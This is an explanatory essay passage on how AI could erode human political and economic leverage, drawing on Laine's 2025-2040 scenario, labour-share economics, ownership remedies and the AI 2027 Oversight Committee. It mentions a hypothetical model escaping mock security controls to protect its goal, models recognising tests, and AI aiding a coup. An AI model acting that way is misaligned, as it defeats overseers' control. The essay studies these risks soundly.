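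Oil states have always needed people. Before 1979 the Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil revenue on the armed forces. In the autumn of 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike and cut off most of its oil exports. The following February the Shah's generals declared the army neutral, and what remained of his government fell. Drago and Laine argue that AI could do the jobs of these workers and soldiers. If so, the record of oil states may understate the danger.

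Oil rulers also depend on foreign buyers for most of their income, so a fall in the world price or a boycott can force them to turn to their citizens for money again. Laurie Brand, whom Ross cites, found that Jordan came under more pressure for political representation in the 1980s, when foreign aid and money from Jordanians working abroad declined. Countries that sell AI services abroad could face the same pressure. But AI could also run farms, factories and armies at home, so a government with enough AI of its own might never have to ask its citizens for money again.

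AI could be safer or more dangerous than oil, depending on who owns the AI companies. The curse that Andersen and Ross describe appeared when oil profits moved from foreign companies to governments. Most AI income currently goes to private companies, so a government that wants some of it has to tax those companies or their shareholders. If millions of people own the shares, directly or through pension funds, the government will still depend on much of the public for its revenue, but if a few founders and investors own most of them, it will depend on those few instead. The many countries with no large AI company could lose wage taxes without gaining anything like oil revenue, which would leave them less able to pay for schools or patronage.

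## A scenario to 2040 in which AI is aligned and people still lose influence

Oil states and voting reforms are real cases, but in none of them could rulers do without people altogether. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* imagines that situation year by year. He published it as three blog posts, all released together in February 2025, shortly before *AI 2027* came out. He deliberately made the story extremely specific instead of describing general trends. Many details will turn out wrong, but they let the reader follow what happens to people's leverage each time a government responds.

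In Laine's scenario, researchers at Anthropic learn by 2027 how to change a model's goals. They start with a model so determined to write a sad novel that it breaks out of mock security controls to undo cheerful edits. After they adjust its internals, it is just as determined to write a happy one. The story doesn't depend on AI turning against anyone. Scott Alexander summarized it as "Extremely slow takeoff, assumes alignment will be solved", a description that survives in the index entry *L Rudolf L*.

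One reader thought Laine had declared the hardest part solved. Another found the assumption plausible but warned that models may soon recognise researchers' tests, so that passing them would prove little. People could lose control sooner and in other ways if the assumption fails, but the scenario shows what can go wrong even if it holds. The transition is "extremely slow" only in relative terms, since office work in rich countries becomes mostly a formality within about five years.

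### Office jobs without much work

The trouble starts with hiring, as in the pyramid Laine later described with Drago. By late 2026 firms have almost stopped hiring software engineers, but few dare to lay off the ones they have. Managers who don't understand the software are afraid of breaking it, and those who do don't want smaller departments. The people who lose out are young and rarely vote, so politicians mostly ignore them.

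By the end of the decade, office workers attend a short meeting, check on the AI systems and approve the decisions that a law or contract requires a person to approve. The real work takes a few hours. They can change the systems' goals with one spoken paragraph. Many feel guilty about their salaries.

Firms keep employees partly because they can't tell which ones matter. Some companies lay off many people, then discover that one of them knew something essential that nobody had written down, or was keeping a project on track, but can't work out who it was. Others buy software to identify such people, and the staff find ways to thwart it. Mass layoffs also provoke online campaigns against the firm. Since profits are rising anyway, most companies leave vacancies unfilled and replace their foreign contractors with AI. India and the Philippines lose much of their income from call centres and similar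 services, and the workers there have no vote in the countries whose firms dropped them.

The remaining office workers are comfortable, but a strike would achieve little because it would stop only the approvals. Their leverage used to come from the economic value of their work, but now they can hold up a company only as long as the law requires their signatures.

Laine's dates already look early, given how lightly the executives surveyed in 2026 were using AI.

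### Laws that require a human signature

Before the 2028 American election, the economically populist wing of the Democrats wants a law to keep people "in the loop" by requiring a human to take part in many corporate and government decisions. Critics object that people will rubber-stamp whatever the AI proposes and collect a salary. Supporters reply that this is the purpose, because it spreads income without much disruption, and that the country isn't yet rich enough for a universal basic income. The Republicans call the plan a jobs programme for Democratic voters and win the presidency, helped by a strong economy. The European Union passes a milder version the same year.

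Such rules are hard to break openly, because governments often use AI systems to check that firms comply, but firms find ways around them. Companies that might prefer to keep their staff have to compete with companies that have none. Between 2030 and 2033, many businesses run entirely by AI move to lightly regulated places and serve their customers from there, using somewhat weaker open models. Executives tell officials off the record that the humans aren't really in the loop anyway, and ask them to drop the rules.

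These laws require a person to be present but not to use their judgement, so customers may be paying for a signature that does not benefit them. Margaret Mitchell's fixed checkpoints would have the same weakness wherever the work had become too complicated for people to follow.

In 2031 and 2032 the American economy grows by 5% a year, and full basic income still looks too expensive. Laine mentions a looming crisis in the fund that pays for Social Security pensions. A rough calculation suggests that he isn't being unreasonable:

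- A payment of $1,000 a month to 340 million people would cost about $4.1 trillion a year.
- Two years of 5% growth would add about $3 trillion to an economy the size of America's in 2025.
- If the federal government collected its usual 17% or so of that, it would have about $0.5 trillion more, or an eighth of the cost.

Congress would have to raise the rest through higher taxes. Even with rapid growth, a country still has to settle the political argument over who should pay, and by this point employees who mostly sign forms have less bargaining power than they had in 2026.

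### Robots, licences and well-connected families

Robots then start doing the jobs that software couldn't. In 2033 manufacturers ship about 40 million humanoid robots. Because robots can work longer hours than people, these do the work of roughly 80 million workers, about half the number of people now employed in the United States. The robots shipped in 2034 can do the work of 240 million people, and those shipped in 2035 the work of about 1.1 billion. These figures are rough, since Laine puts all robot labour in existence in 2035 at about 1 billion workers, less than that year's shipments alone. By 2034 robots can in principle do all of the work in construction, farming and plumbing. Energy, raw materials, land and regulation limit how many robots people can build and use.

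American politics responds quickly. In the 2032 campaign the Democrats promise to reserve more jobs for humans in government, education and law, and to retrain manual workers. A few months before the vote, about a hundred thousand people lose their jobs directly to robots. Many voters don't want to retrain for a ceremonial post in a bureaucracy whose culture they dislike, and the Republicans narrowly keep the White House by promising something else.

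They pass it in 2033 as the PROSPER Act, short for Promoting Robot Ownership and Small-business Prosperity through Economic Restructuring. It works much like the American rules that make carmakers sell through local dealers:

1. Robotics companies may not sell robot services directly to consumers, though defence and mining are exempt.
2. Anyone else who wants to sell these services needs a licence for a particular territory, usually a state legislative district of 30,000 to 150,000 people.
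3. Local authorities grant the licences, and a business may operate in only one territory.
4. Ordinary Americans can apply for loans to buy the robots.

In Laine's example, Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona, borrows money from the government, buys ten plumbing robots and rents them to his neighbours. The robots fix the pipes, and AI handles the planning and accounts. Joe does very little, but because he is a small businessman on paper, nobody can call him a welfare recipient.

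Any other owner's robots would do the job equally well, so if the town lets in many providers, they undercut one another until nobody makes a profit. A licence is therefore valuable only if few others hold one, and the people with the most money and contacts usually get these licences. They then persuade the town not to admit newcomers, partly by influencing local opinion. In some places the leader of an AI-powered personality cult announces who deserves a licence. Competition law prevents outright monopolies, so most towns have at least two providers of each service.

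A town of 100,000 people with ten kinds of robot service and three providers of each would have thirty licence holders. Even if each supported a family of four, that would be only 120 people. Laine describes a society that increasingly revolves around the few families who hold something that earns money, whether licences, shares, property or a guaranteed post. Marrying into such a family becomes a common ambition. Many other people give up on earning an income and move to wherever housing is cheapest.

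The act does what it promised in a narrow sense. The owners are local, the robotics companies can't sell directly to households, and elected politicians designed the arrangement. But voters had asked for a share of the robots, and they got a licensing system that thirty families could control more easily than the voters could.

This is also one of the less convincing steps. A hundred thousand residents could demand that the town hand out licences by lottery, or make them expire after two years. Laine would presumably answer that the owners can afford better persuasion than everyone else, and that by the 2030s AI produces almost all the culture people consume. But he never shows why no town manages it, and a few successful towns would be enough to give the others the idea.

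### Payments, pledges and borders

In the European Union, slower adoption softens the shock but leaves the economy so weak that no one can be sure a basic income is affordable. Each interest group fights for its own privileges and opposes equal payments for all. By 2036 nearly everyone lives on some regular payment from the state, in return for taking part in elaborate bureaucracies and cultural rituals. The patronage network behind the payments is too complicated for any human to understand without AI. If a payment stops, people can't find out who decided that or which party would restore it, so voting does little to protect them. A basic income might not have paid them more, but everyone could have seen when a government cut it.

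China's Communist Party adapts with less debate. As other careers close, more people want to join the Party, which creates many more posts for those who follow its principles. It also converts most of the army to AI so that unrest among human soldiers can't threaten it. In 2034 it tells citizens to accept a freeze in living standards at about $37,000 a person (in 2025 dollars, adjusted for prices) while the state spends the gains from growth on robots to keep up with the United States. Citizens can't refuse, because for years AI has checked almost every digital message in the country for dissent.

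Much of the developing world loses its factory jobs as well as its call centres, because American and Chinese robots make everything more cheaply. These countries send money abroad to buy robots, most of which go to the government and the elite. Cheap military drones and constant surveillance remove the danger of revolt, so rulers have no practical reason to share. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks, shut off nearly all trade and declare themselves "human-only". They attract immigrants from rich countries who couldn't cope with the changes at home. A few dictatorships abuse or kill their own people. The worst is North Korea, which lets a large part of its population starve.

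The great powers do react to this. After a power struggle set off by the events in North Korea, the Chinese Party commits itself to the permanent existence of at least a billion Han Chinese. It guarantees them the freedom to have children and a standard of living worth about $40,000 a year, but keeps permanent control of ideology. This is a real protection, but nobody outside the Party can enforce it, and it doesn't mention the country's minorities. In the United States, public outrage over atrocities in Venezuela in 2036 leads the president to overthrow its government, which now takes almost no effort. American voters can still get their way on a question like this, where the powerful have to give up almost nothing.

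In Laine's scenario, by 2030 criminals can get AI models that will design a pandemic virus. The security services of both great powers worry about this less than they otherwise would, because armies and industries that run on robots would survive even if most of the population died. American war plans already provide for AI to take over from any industrial leaders who are killed. Governments might still want to protect people from disease, but they would no longer need to do so to stay in power.

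### What spreads fastest

By 2040 the world's manufacturing output is more than a thousand times its 2025 level, and robots can do the work of 4.5 trillion people. Much of this output goes into competition between the United States and China and into status contests among the very rich. A growing share goes into dealings between AI systems that have almost nothing to do with people. Spending on ordinary people has become like foreign aid, which most politicians approve of but keep cutting.

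Laine expects governments to find it hard to spend more than 1% of their resources on people. Even 1% of manufactured goods would be ten times what the world's factories made in 2025. Almost all Americans in the story are reasonably well off, and doctors can cure every disease. Billions of people elsewhere are still poor, but a small share of the robot economy's output should make them comfortable within a few years. This is close to what Kulveit and his co-authors call relative disempowerment.

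The AI systems are still obedient at this point, but people decide almost nothing. Laine's explanation is that an AI can carry out its owner's order even when the owner can't control the consequences. He imagines a thousand people giving orders to a thousand AI systems.

Suppose half the owners of AI systems ask for parks and the other half ask for mines, and every system does exactly what its owner wants. A year later, the mine owners have metal to build more robots, while the others have parks. The mine owners can then put more robots to work on their next orders. After enough rounds, nearly all robots are digging, though nobody wanted a world of mines and no robot disobeyed. Laine describes the result as "the solution to the equation: what propagates fastest?"

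Laine extends the pressure that Critch described among companies to the whole economy and to governments. The United States and China each fear losing if they slow down. Billionaires who drop out of the race lose their importance, and others replace them. Those who stay in grow richer every year, so they have no reason to stop, and they no longer understand what the machines are doing.

One reader couldn't see why people would need to understand the world if their AI systems were fully helpful, since an owner could ask for a good outcome. The story suggests that understanding would help only if it let many owners act together, because honest advice to a single park owner would leave her as stuck as the owner of Hammer Co.

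Another reader made Christiano's point that kindness is only a slight competitive disadvantage. That depends on how much of their output owners spend on it. Suppose two owners each start with half the world's robots, and one reinvests everything and doubles her stock every year. If the other spends a tenth of his output on people and reinvests the rest, his stock grows by 90% a year, and after fifty years he has about 7% of the robots. If he spends only a hundredth, he still has about 44%.

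Laine called this a good point but expected competition among more intelligent actors to be tighter and leave less room for waste. He saw plausible arguments for two opposite long-run outcomes, competition that leaves nothing to spare and a permanent order that nobody can change. The reader preferred the second, because machines can copy their goals without errors and so need never drift from them. In the reader's version, whoever sets the goals at the start keeps their influence for ever, which doesn't help anyone who had no say then.

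The calculation suggests that people could survive and live well. It gives much less reason to think that they would be in charge, because receiving 1% of the output gives someone no say over the other 99%. *nice ish smooth takeoff with imperfect safeguards probably* describes a similar problem, which it calls "death by evolution". One remedy it discusses is to send digital copies of human minds to every star at once, so that they have perhaps ten years to establish themselves before fast-spreading AI arrives. The writer doesn't believe that people would get those ten years.

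### What readers disputed

Some readers thought the whole story too slow. One objected that AI progress seems to "mysteriously decelerate" around 2030. Laine replied that it doesn't. From about 2028 AI systems do AI research at unprecedented speed, but they still have to wait for expensive experiments, and a lack of intelligence holds back hardly anything in the economy, so people stop noticing that the systems are improving. Another reader suggested that progress might really slow because the spending on computing power behind recent progress can't keep growing at the same rate after 2030.

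The first reader wasn't persuaded. He expected that within a year or two the robot economy would grow as fast as grass, which can double in a week or so. He took Laine to mean that the robots would take about a year to double and would continue at that pace for decades. Laine's figures for the late 2030s are faster than that. Robot labour grows more than sevenfold between 2039 and 2040, doubling about every four months.

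If the reader is right, robots would arrive too soon after the end of office work for two elections and a licensing act to take place in between, so most of the politics in Laine's story would never happen. The result would look more like *AI 2027*. AI has so far spread slowly through firms, which fits Laine's story better but is little evidence of how quickly factories could copy themselves.

One reader objected that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would replace the United States government, because they would own the robots that could fight. Laine thought politicians, for all their faults, are good at recognising threats to their power, and pointed out that there is one government but several competing companies. The reader answered that the American state would become less competent over the next ten to fifteen years and that too many people in it can block a decision. The reader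 added that by the time companies could obviously replace every worker, they could also build an army.

Laine's story partly supports him. By 2026 the AI companies in it depend on the government for electricity connections, building permits and military contracts, and they usually do what the government hints they should. Laine doesn't mention the companies in the later 2030s, which leaves open how their relationship with the state ends. For someone living on a payment in Prescott or Lisbon, it may make little difference whether the companies or the state end up in control.

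The same reader hoped that a few ethically minded people inside the AI companies would look after everyone else. Laine put more weight on how ruling elites see themselves. American leaders like to think of themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders as guardians of a civilisation. He cited Christopher Brown's book *Moral Capital*, on the origins of the British campaign against slavery. As Laine reads it, the early campaigners cared less about the welfare of enslaved people than about the insult to Britain's view of itself as a uniquely liberal country, and a powerless group gained protection because its oppressors were embarrassed.

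This is the most hopeful idea in the exchange, and the Chinese Party's pledge in the story fits it. But British ships had been carrying enslaved people across the Atlantic for well over a century before the campaign began. The enslaved also had some power, since a large revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery in 1833. An elite's self-image can also change. In Laine's story, the American elite still feels some duty towards poorer people in the mid-2030s, but the feeling fades as its members come to sense that their position no longer depends on those people.

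One reader wanted a U.S. constitutional amendment with a guarantee similar to the Chinese pledge, and thought it would be easier to ask for now than later. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory supports this view. The reader added that AI systems might enforce a constitution more faithfully than a president or dictator would. That might be true if their makers built them to put the constitution above the person giving orders, but the AI systems in Laine's story obey their owners and rulers.

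## Whether owning capital keeps people powerful

Christiano told Critch that if machines do the work, their owners will get the proceeds. Many people reply to stories like Laine's in the same way, saying that anyone who loses their wages could live on shares, a pension or a public dividend. Capital means everything productive other than labour, such as factories, software and data centres, and people also use the word for the money that buys them. The reply works only if income goes to owners, if ordinary people are among them, and if owning something gives people a say in what happens to it.

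### How income divides between workers and owners

A country's income goes either to workers, as wages, or to the owners of capital, as profits, rent and interest. Workers have received roughly 60% of it for a very long time. The economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell discuss how surprising this is, given how much work machines have taken over since the Industrial Revolution, in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any work a person can.)

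The future split of income between workers and owners of capital depends largely on how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5.

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can make from given amounts of capital and labour. One common version keeps the elasticity constant:

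output = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

K is capital, L is labour, σ is the elasticity, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much capital contributes. If firms compete, and pay for each machine and each hour of work what it adds to output, then:

owners' income ÷ workers' income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^r

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40, so the ratio of owners' income to workers' income is two thirds. Capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, r is one half, so the ratio rises tenfold to about 6.7 and workers get 13% of income. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1, so the ratio falls to a hundredth of its original value and workers get 99%. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the shares don't change.

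| | Output | Workers get | Owners get | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| A hundred times the capital, elasticity 0.5 | 165.6 | 164.5 | 1.1 | 99% |
| A hundred times the capital, elasticity 2 | 2,116 | 276 | 1,840 | 13% |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is low, a worker with a hundred hammers still has only two hands, so most of the hammers are nearly worthless and workers are scarce. When the elasticity is high, capital can increasingly do the work without workers.

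Workers earn more in the last row, where their share collapses, than in the row where they get almost everything, so a small labour share doesn't have to mean poverty. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that automation can raise wages while reducing labour's share, as long as that share starts above a certain level. But the economist Paul Krugman recalls that David Ricardo, writing during the Industrial Revolution, changed his mind and concluded that machines could push wages down even as total output grew. Wages can also rise at first and collapse later, as they do in the curve in the gradual disempowerment paper.

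With an elasticity of 2, workers would lose leverage as capital grew, even though their wages would rise to 4.6 times the starting level. A general strike would cut output by 84% at the start, but by only 24% after capital had grown a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, a general strike would stop production completely at either point.

### Which case fits AI

Nearly all the historical evidence points to a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the American economy. They add that most inventions save labour. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that did the same job, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers,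 so inventors would have more reason to improve the robots. Since they have mostly made workers more productive instead, firms were probably short of workers.

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, treats AI hardware as a separate kind of capital and estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89 between AI and the combination of skilled workers and their equipment. This suggests that across the economy AI has so far made skilled workers more useful instead of replacing them. The estimate doesn't measure how easily all capital replaces all labour, and it comes from years when there was little AI to measure. After adjusting for quality, the stock of AI hardware grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, but it was still worth less than 5% as much as US buildings and other structures.

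Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expect the elasticity to rise once robots and software no longer need people to operate them, though they don't predict when. They think the rise would require only that people accept a machine-made alternative to most things, not that machines do every job. Some customers might always want a human barber, for example, but if enough were happy with a robot, barbers as a group would earn a shrinking share of the country's income.

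The economist Thomas Piketty argues that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital lowered returns and raised wages, but will probably be right about an automated future. They expect that without a tax on capital, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when the shift to automation happened, or to their heirs.

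Another economist, Albrecht (2026), replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a falling labour share is very different from one that falls to zero. For the share to reach zero, machines would have to replace people perfectly at everything, or capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever, and investors might stop adding capital long before that. Suppose an investor buys a machine for $100,000 and wants a 4% annual return after depreciation. If the machine loses 30% of its value each year, as Trammell and Patel report for AI chips, it must earn $34,000 a year or she won't buy another. Rapid progress makes new machines more capable but also makes existing ones obsolete sooner, which raises the amount a machine must earn. Albrecht thinks capital's share could rise to 50%, 60% or even 70% and stop there.

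He is right that a labor share of zero is an extreme case, and the argument about leverage doesn't depend on it. If workers received 30% of income, governments and firms would still depend on them, but much less than they do now.

### Who the owners are

Far fewer people own shares than earn wages. If a hundred households received $10 million a year in dividends, divided the way American households' holdings of public shares were in 2023 by Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest household would get $5.4 million. The next nine would get about $430,000 each, the next forty $15,000 each, and the poorest fifty $2,000 each. Most of those fifty would get nothing, because 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. If dividends grew a hundredfold, someone with one share would do well, but people without shares would still get nothing.

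Poorer people mostly own kinds of wealth that would contribute little to an automated economy. About half of what the poorest half of Americans own is property, usually their own home, and an ordinary house does nothing to help build robots or data centres. Most people also can't invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries face the same problem. They have been catching up by combining imported machines with their own cheap labour, and they would lose this route if machines could run without workers.

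Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024) explains why people who start without capital would struggle to get any. At present, it is surprisingly hard to buy talent. Rich people often can't tell who is good, there are few outstanding people to hire, and many of them care more about their work than about pay. Samuel Langley had generous funding for his flying machine, but the Wright brothers beat him with the resources of a bicycle shop. AI talent would be easier to buy, since anyone with enough computing power could run as many copies of an AI engineer as they liked. Investors could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for founders, leaving few openings for people whose main asset was ability.

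Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the result as a frozen distribution of wealth, in which AI gives everyone equally good investment advice, so every fortune grows at the same rate and the ranking of fortunes stays the same. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow, because the rich would keep earning higher returns.

Many readers took Laine to be advising people to save. In the comments on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, some replied that in a very rich world even tiny savings would buy a comfortable life. Laine agreed that comfort was probably not the problem, at least if people stayed in control, and said his main point was about power. Another reader doubted that money would beat talent, arguing that Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic despite having more cash, data and computing power. That is a good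 argument that money alone doesn't decide the outcome today, but Google's rivals got ahead because of exceptional people, an advantage Laine expects to disappear.

### How owners might lose control

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who blogs as Beren, offers the account of owners' decline that Critch left out. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people living off AI to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, and building factories and railways took a great deal of capital. Within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force in society. He gives five reasons why this could happen to human owners in general:

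1. The most valuable kind of capital changes. It went from land to factories, and next it might be computing power or AI systems.
2. Nobody can invest in everything. An index fund buys a slice of every large public company, but much of the growth is in new firms that aren't yet on any index.
3. Owners can't capture all the gains. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could charge nearly all of it as rent, but he couldn't tell how much a factory on the same land would make.
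4. Each round of growth dilutes the original owners. If they lose 1% of their share of the economy each time, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, they have less than 1% after seven.
5. Managers know more than shareholders. This gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that worked faster than any investor could follow.

Beren thinks people could become extremely rich while losing power. He expects the loss to take decades or even centuries, and political power to last longer than economic power.

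When Beren reposted *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that most of the old landowning class is gone and that people notice only the survivors. Even if the first reader is right, the families that stayed rich no longer run their countries, which was Beren's point.

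A stronger objection concerned alignment. The reader argued that having completely loyal AI systems would be like an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had their own share of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to making them richer. Those industrialists and workers would have found the new investments and known what the factories were worth. This answers most of the five reasons, as long as the loyal systems are as good as any others. Beren's third and fourth reasons also require somebody else to receive what the owners lose. AI systems could only do so if they were able to keep and invest money for themselves. Beren wants to prevent this by keeping AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially from being created. He sees little commercial reason to build such systems, but worries that firms will keep giving AI a little more freedom until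 they exist.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, describes how owners might lose control even if AI never owns anything. In "The Silent Consensus" (November 2026), from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, decide on investments and run the factories better than people could. If human involvement only slows such a company down, its managers and owners have a strong reason to "take their hands off the wheel". As in Hammer Co.'s town, this can happen without anyone wanting it or any AI rebelling. Ball thinks many people in the industry quietly regard this outcome as inevitable. He rejects it, but admits it is hard to describe a convincing alternative.

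Owners in Ball's story still receive their profits. Similarly, anyone with a pension fund already gets a return from hundreds of companies they couldn't name. They don't need to watch these companies because managers, auditors and courts do it for them. In Ball's company, no person understands the business well enough to oversee it. Honest advice from the AI would help the owners only if they could act on it without falling behind a rival.

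Ordinary owners could also lose their wealth to other people. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a hypothetical in which some nobles make the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that they can legally ruin the others. Small shareholders could lose out in the same way to people with better AI lawyers. Even large owners depend on the state. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, points out that owners with no army and no economic role hold only pieces of paper that the state has agreed to respect. In a war for survival, he expects the state to arrest them and take the factories, and the same AI systems would go on doing the same jobs.

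### Who could cancel the remedies

Capital is therefore poor protection for most people unless governments spread its income or ownership. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Epoch AI, 2026), Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives citizens.

A universal income comes near the bottom of their ranking. Citizens can influence the companies that generate the money only through the politicians they elect, so the next legislature could cancel the income with an ordinary vote, or leave it unchanged while prices rose. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be too fatalistic, given what rich countries already pay to pensioners and disabled people. But the people with the most influence over a repeal would also gain the most from it. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, the government pays everyone about $12,000 a year, funded by taxes on AI capital and consumption.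 Low-skilled workers gain, but skilled workers and entrepreneurs lose, output shrinks and investment in AI stalls.

The token tax that *Position* proposes could raise the money. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. A 10% tax would add ten cents to each dollar of use. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so a country with no AI companies could still tax foreign ones, and companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their headquarters. This matters because capital can leave quickly. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors send all new investment to whichever of two countries has lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade if returns are 5% a year, or after one year if returns are 100%.

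Cloud companies would check the AI companies' token counts and, if the check failed, apply a standard rate or inspect the model. Companies that run models on their own computers would be harder to tax, and the proposal leaves this as an open problem. It also exempts AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. Hammer Co. would therefore owe none of this tax, since the software that replaced its workers is a business purchase.

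A legislature could repeal a token tax as easily as a universal income. A small country might also have to drop the tax under foreign pressure, and the proposal lists a veto by the AI superpowers as one objection. The United States, for example, could threaten tariffs or tell its companies to stop serving the country. Acting early, as the proposal's supporters want, may also hurt workers. Albrecht argues that while workers still matter to production, taxing capital lowers their wages by reducing investment. His argument applies less to a tax that exempts business use, but such a tax also raises less money.

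Public ownership is harder to undo. A sovereign wealth fund such as Norway's receives its dividends wherever the companies move, and it can vote as a shareholder. But the government still decides who gets the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from such a fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend.

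Trammell and Ho's next step is universal basic capital, in which the government gives each citizen shares. To cancel it, a government would have to seize private property from millions of voters, which is much harder than cutting a budget. Citizens could still lose their shares by selling them, so the government might have to limit sales. Managers could also pay out less or issue new shares to others. Early steps in this direction are small. One of Laine's readers mentions the American scheme that gives newborns $1,000 in an investment account, which at 7% a year would grow to about $3,400 by age eighteen.

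None of these remedies would replace the power to strike. Trammell and Ho therefore consider an extreme version, in which each citizen's share comes with a switch that can shut down a real piece of equipment. People could then turn off capital as workers once withheld labour. Trammell and Ho mention the dangers of building such switches into critical machinery, and offer the idea mainly to show what real control would involve. A government could have engineers bypass the switches, but not easily in secret.

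Trammell and Patel similarly suggested that people might keep a say in government because technology will enable many of them to do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper replied under their essay that a virus kills people but doesn't damage data centres, so it would threaten a state less as the state relied more on machines. He added that if the threat did work, a government would have a reason to want fewer people around. A switch on a power station avoids the first problem because it threatens something the state needs.

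## A few people in control of aligned AI

If AI systems ran the police, the courts and the army, property owners would depend on whoever gave those systems orders. Even if alignment research succeeds, somebody has to decide whose intentions the AI will follow.

### The Oversight Committee

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers solve alignment and AI does what it should, but a few people still hold the power. This ending is only months slower than the one in which humanity dies, so it isn't an example of a slow transition.

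In October 2027, a newspaper publishes the leaked memo about Agent-4. White House officials, worried about the AI, job losses and OpenBrain's growing power, expand the government's contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management committee of officials and company leaders. They also consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but back off when employees protest. The committee then votes six to four to slow down. In the other ending, where humanity dies, it votes six to four to carry on.

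Slowing down shrinks OpenBrain's lead over China. To protect the remaining lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He shuts down the advanced AI projects of five American rivals and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. The rivals' chief executives accept this in return for concessions, including places in the project. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.

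A few of these people fantasise about taking over the world. The document that tells OpenBrain's AI how to behave, known as the Spec, is vague about whose orders count, and seems to put the company's leaders at the top. The committee adopts some rules to stop any one member from exploiting this:

- The whole committee must approve changes to the Spec, which now tells AI systems not to help with unapproved attempts to alter the goals of future systems.
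- Every member can read the logs of what everyone else asks the AI, with help from staff and AI assistants.

Other things restrain them too. The first safer models reason in readable English, which makes a secret loyalty hard to hide, and anyone who plots has to worry that a colleague will tell the press. But the later models' reasoning is no longer readable, so researchers have to rely on older AI systems to check them.

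The committee's rules protect its members from one another. A member who asked the AI how to get rid of a colleague would soon be caught. But if all the members wanted to stay in power, they could approve the necessary changes together, and only they would see their plans in the logs.

In March 2028 the committee has to decide who may use its AI, the world's best campaign adviser. It gives both main parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because members expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if a committee picks the next president. Later that year voters ask the Vice President, who is running for president, who controls the AI. He mentions a group of security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to take control, and he replies that Congress would be too slow. This satisfies most voters, and he wins easily. The election is mostly fair,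 but neither candidate could promise voters a vote on who sits on the committee.

*AI 2027* argues that this arrangement is unlikely to last. People would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back, and its members would then have to give up that power or use AI to end democracy. The committee could also lose control if its members disagreed. A member who wanted power to be widely shared could alert Congress, which would have real influence as long as the AI systems weren't all working for one side. Control might then pass to Congress and later to the public.

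On the other hand, some members might have no scruples, and others might fear that a more open government would use AI to uncover their past crimes. The AI could also offer them a plan that looked democratic and was almost certain to work. In the story, it has already helped to organise a bloodless coup in China. AI 2027 says the struggle would probably have taken place in 2028, because the AI of that year could already foresee it. By 2030 the members would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if nobody else did.

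The summary of *AI 2027* calls this outcome the "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" and considers it fortunate that the committee members mostly use their power to benefit others. *AI 2027* stresses that the ending is a forecast, not a recommendation, and that it makes optimistic technical assumptions. A footnote explains that this ending was harder to write because it aimed for a good outcome from a difficult start. *AI 2027* presents it as a best guess at how humanity could muddle through, with help from luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

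The committee also depends on one company being far ahead. In a later scenario from the same project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals are a month behind OpenBrain. With a gap that small, the companies would have more bargaining power if a president tried to merge them, though a merger would still put their AI under one organization's control.

### Pace and centralisation

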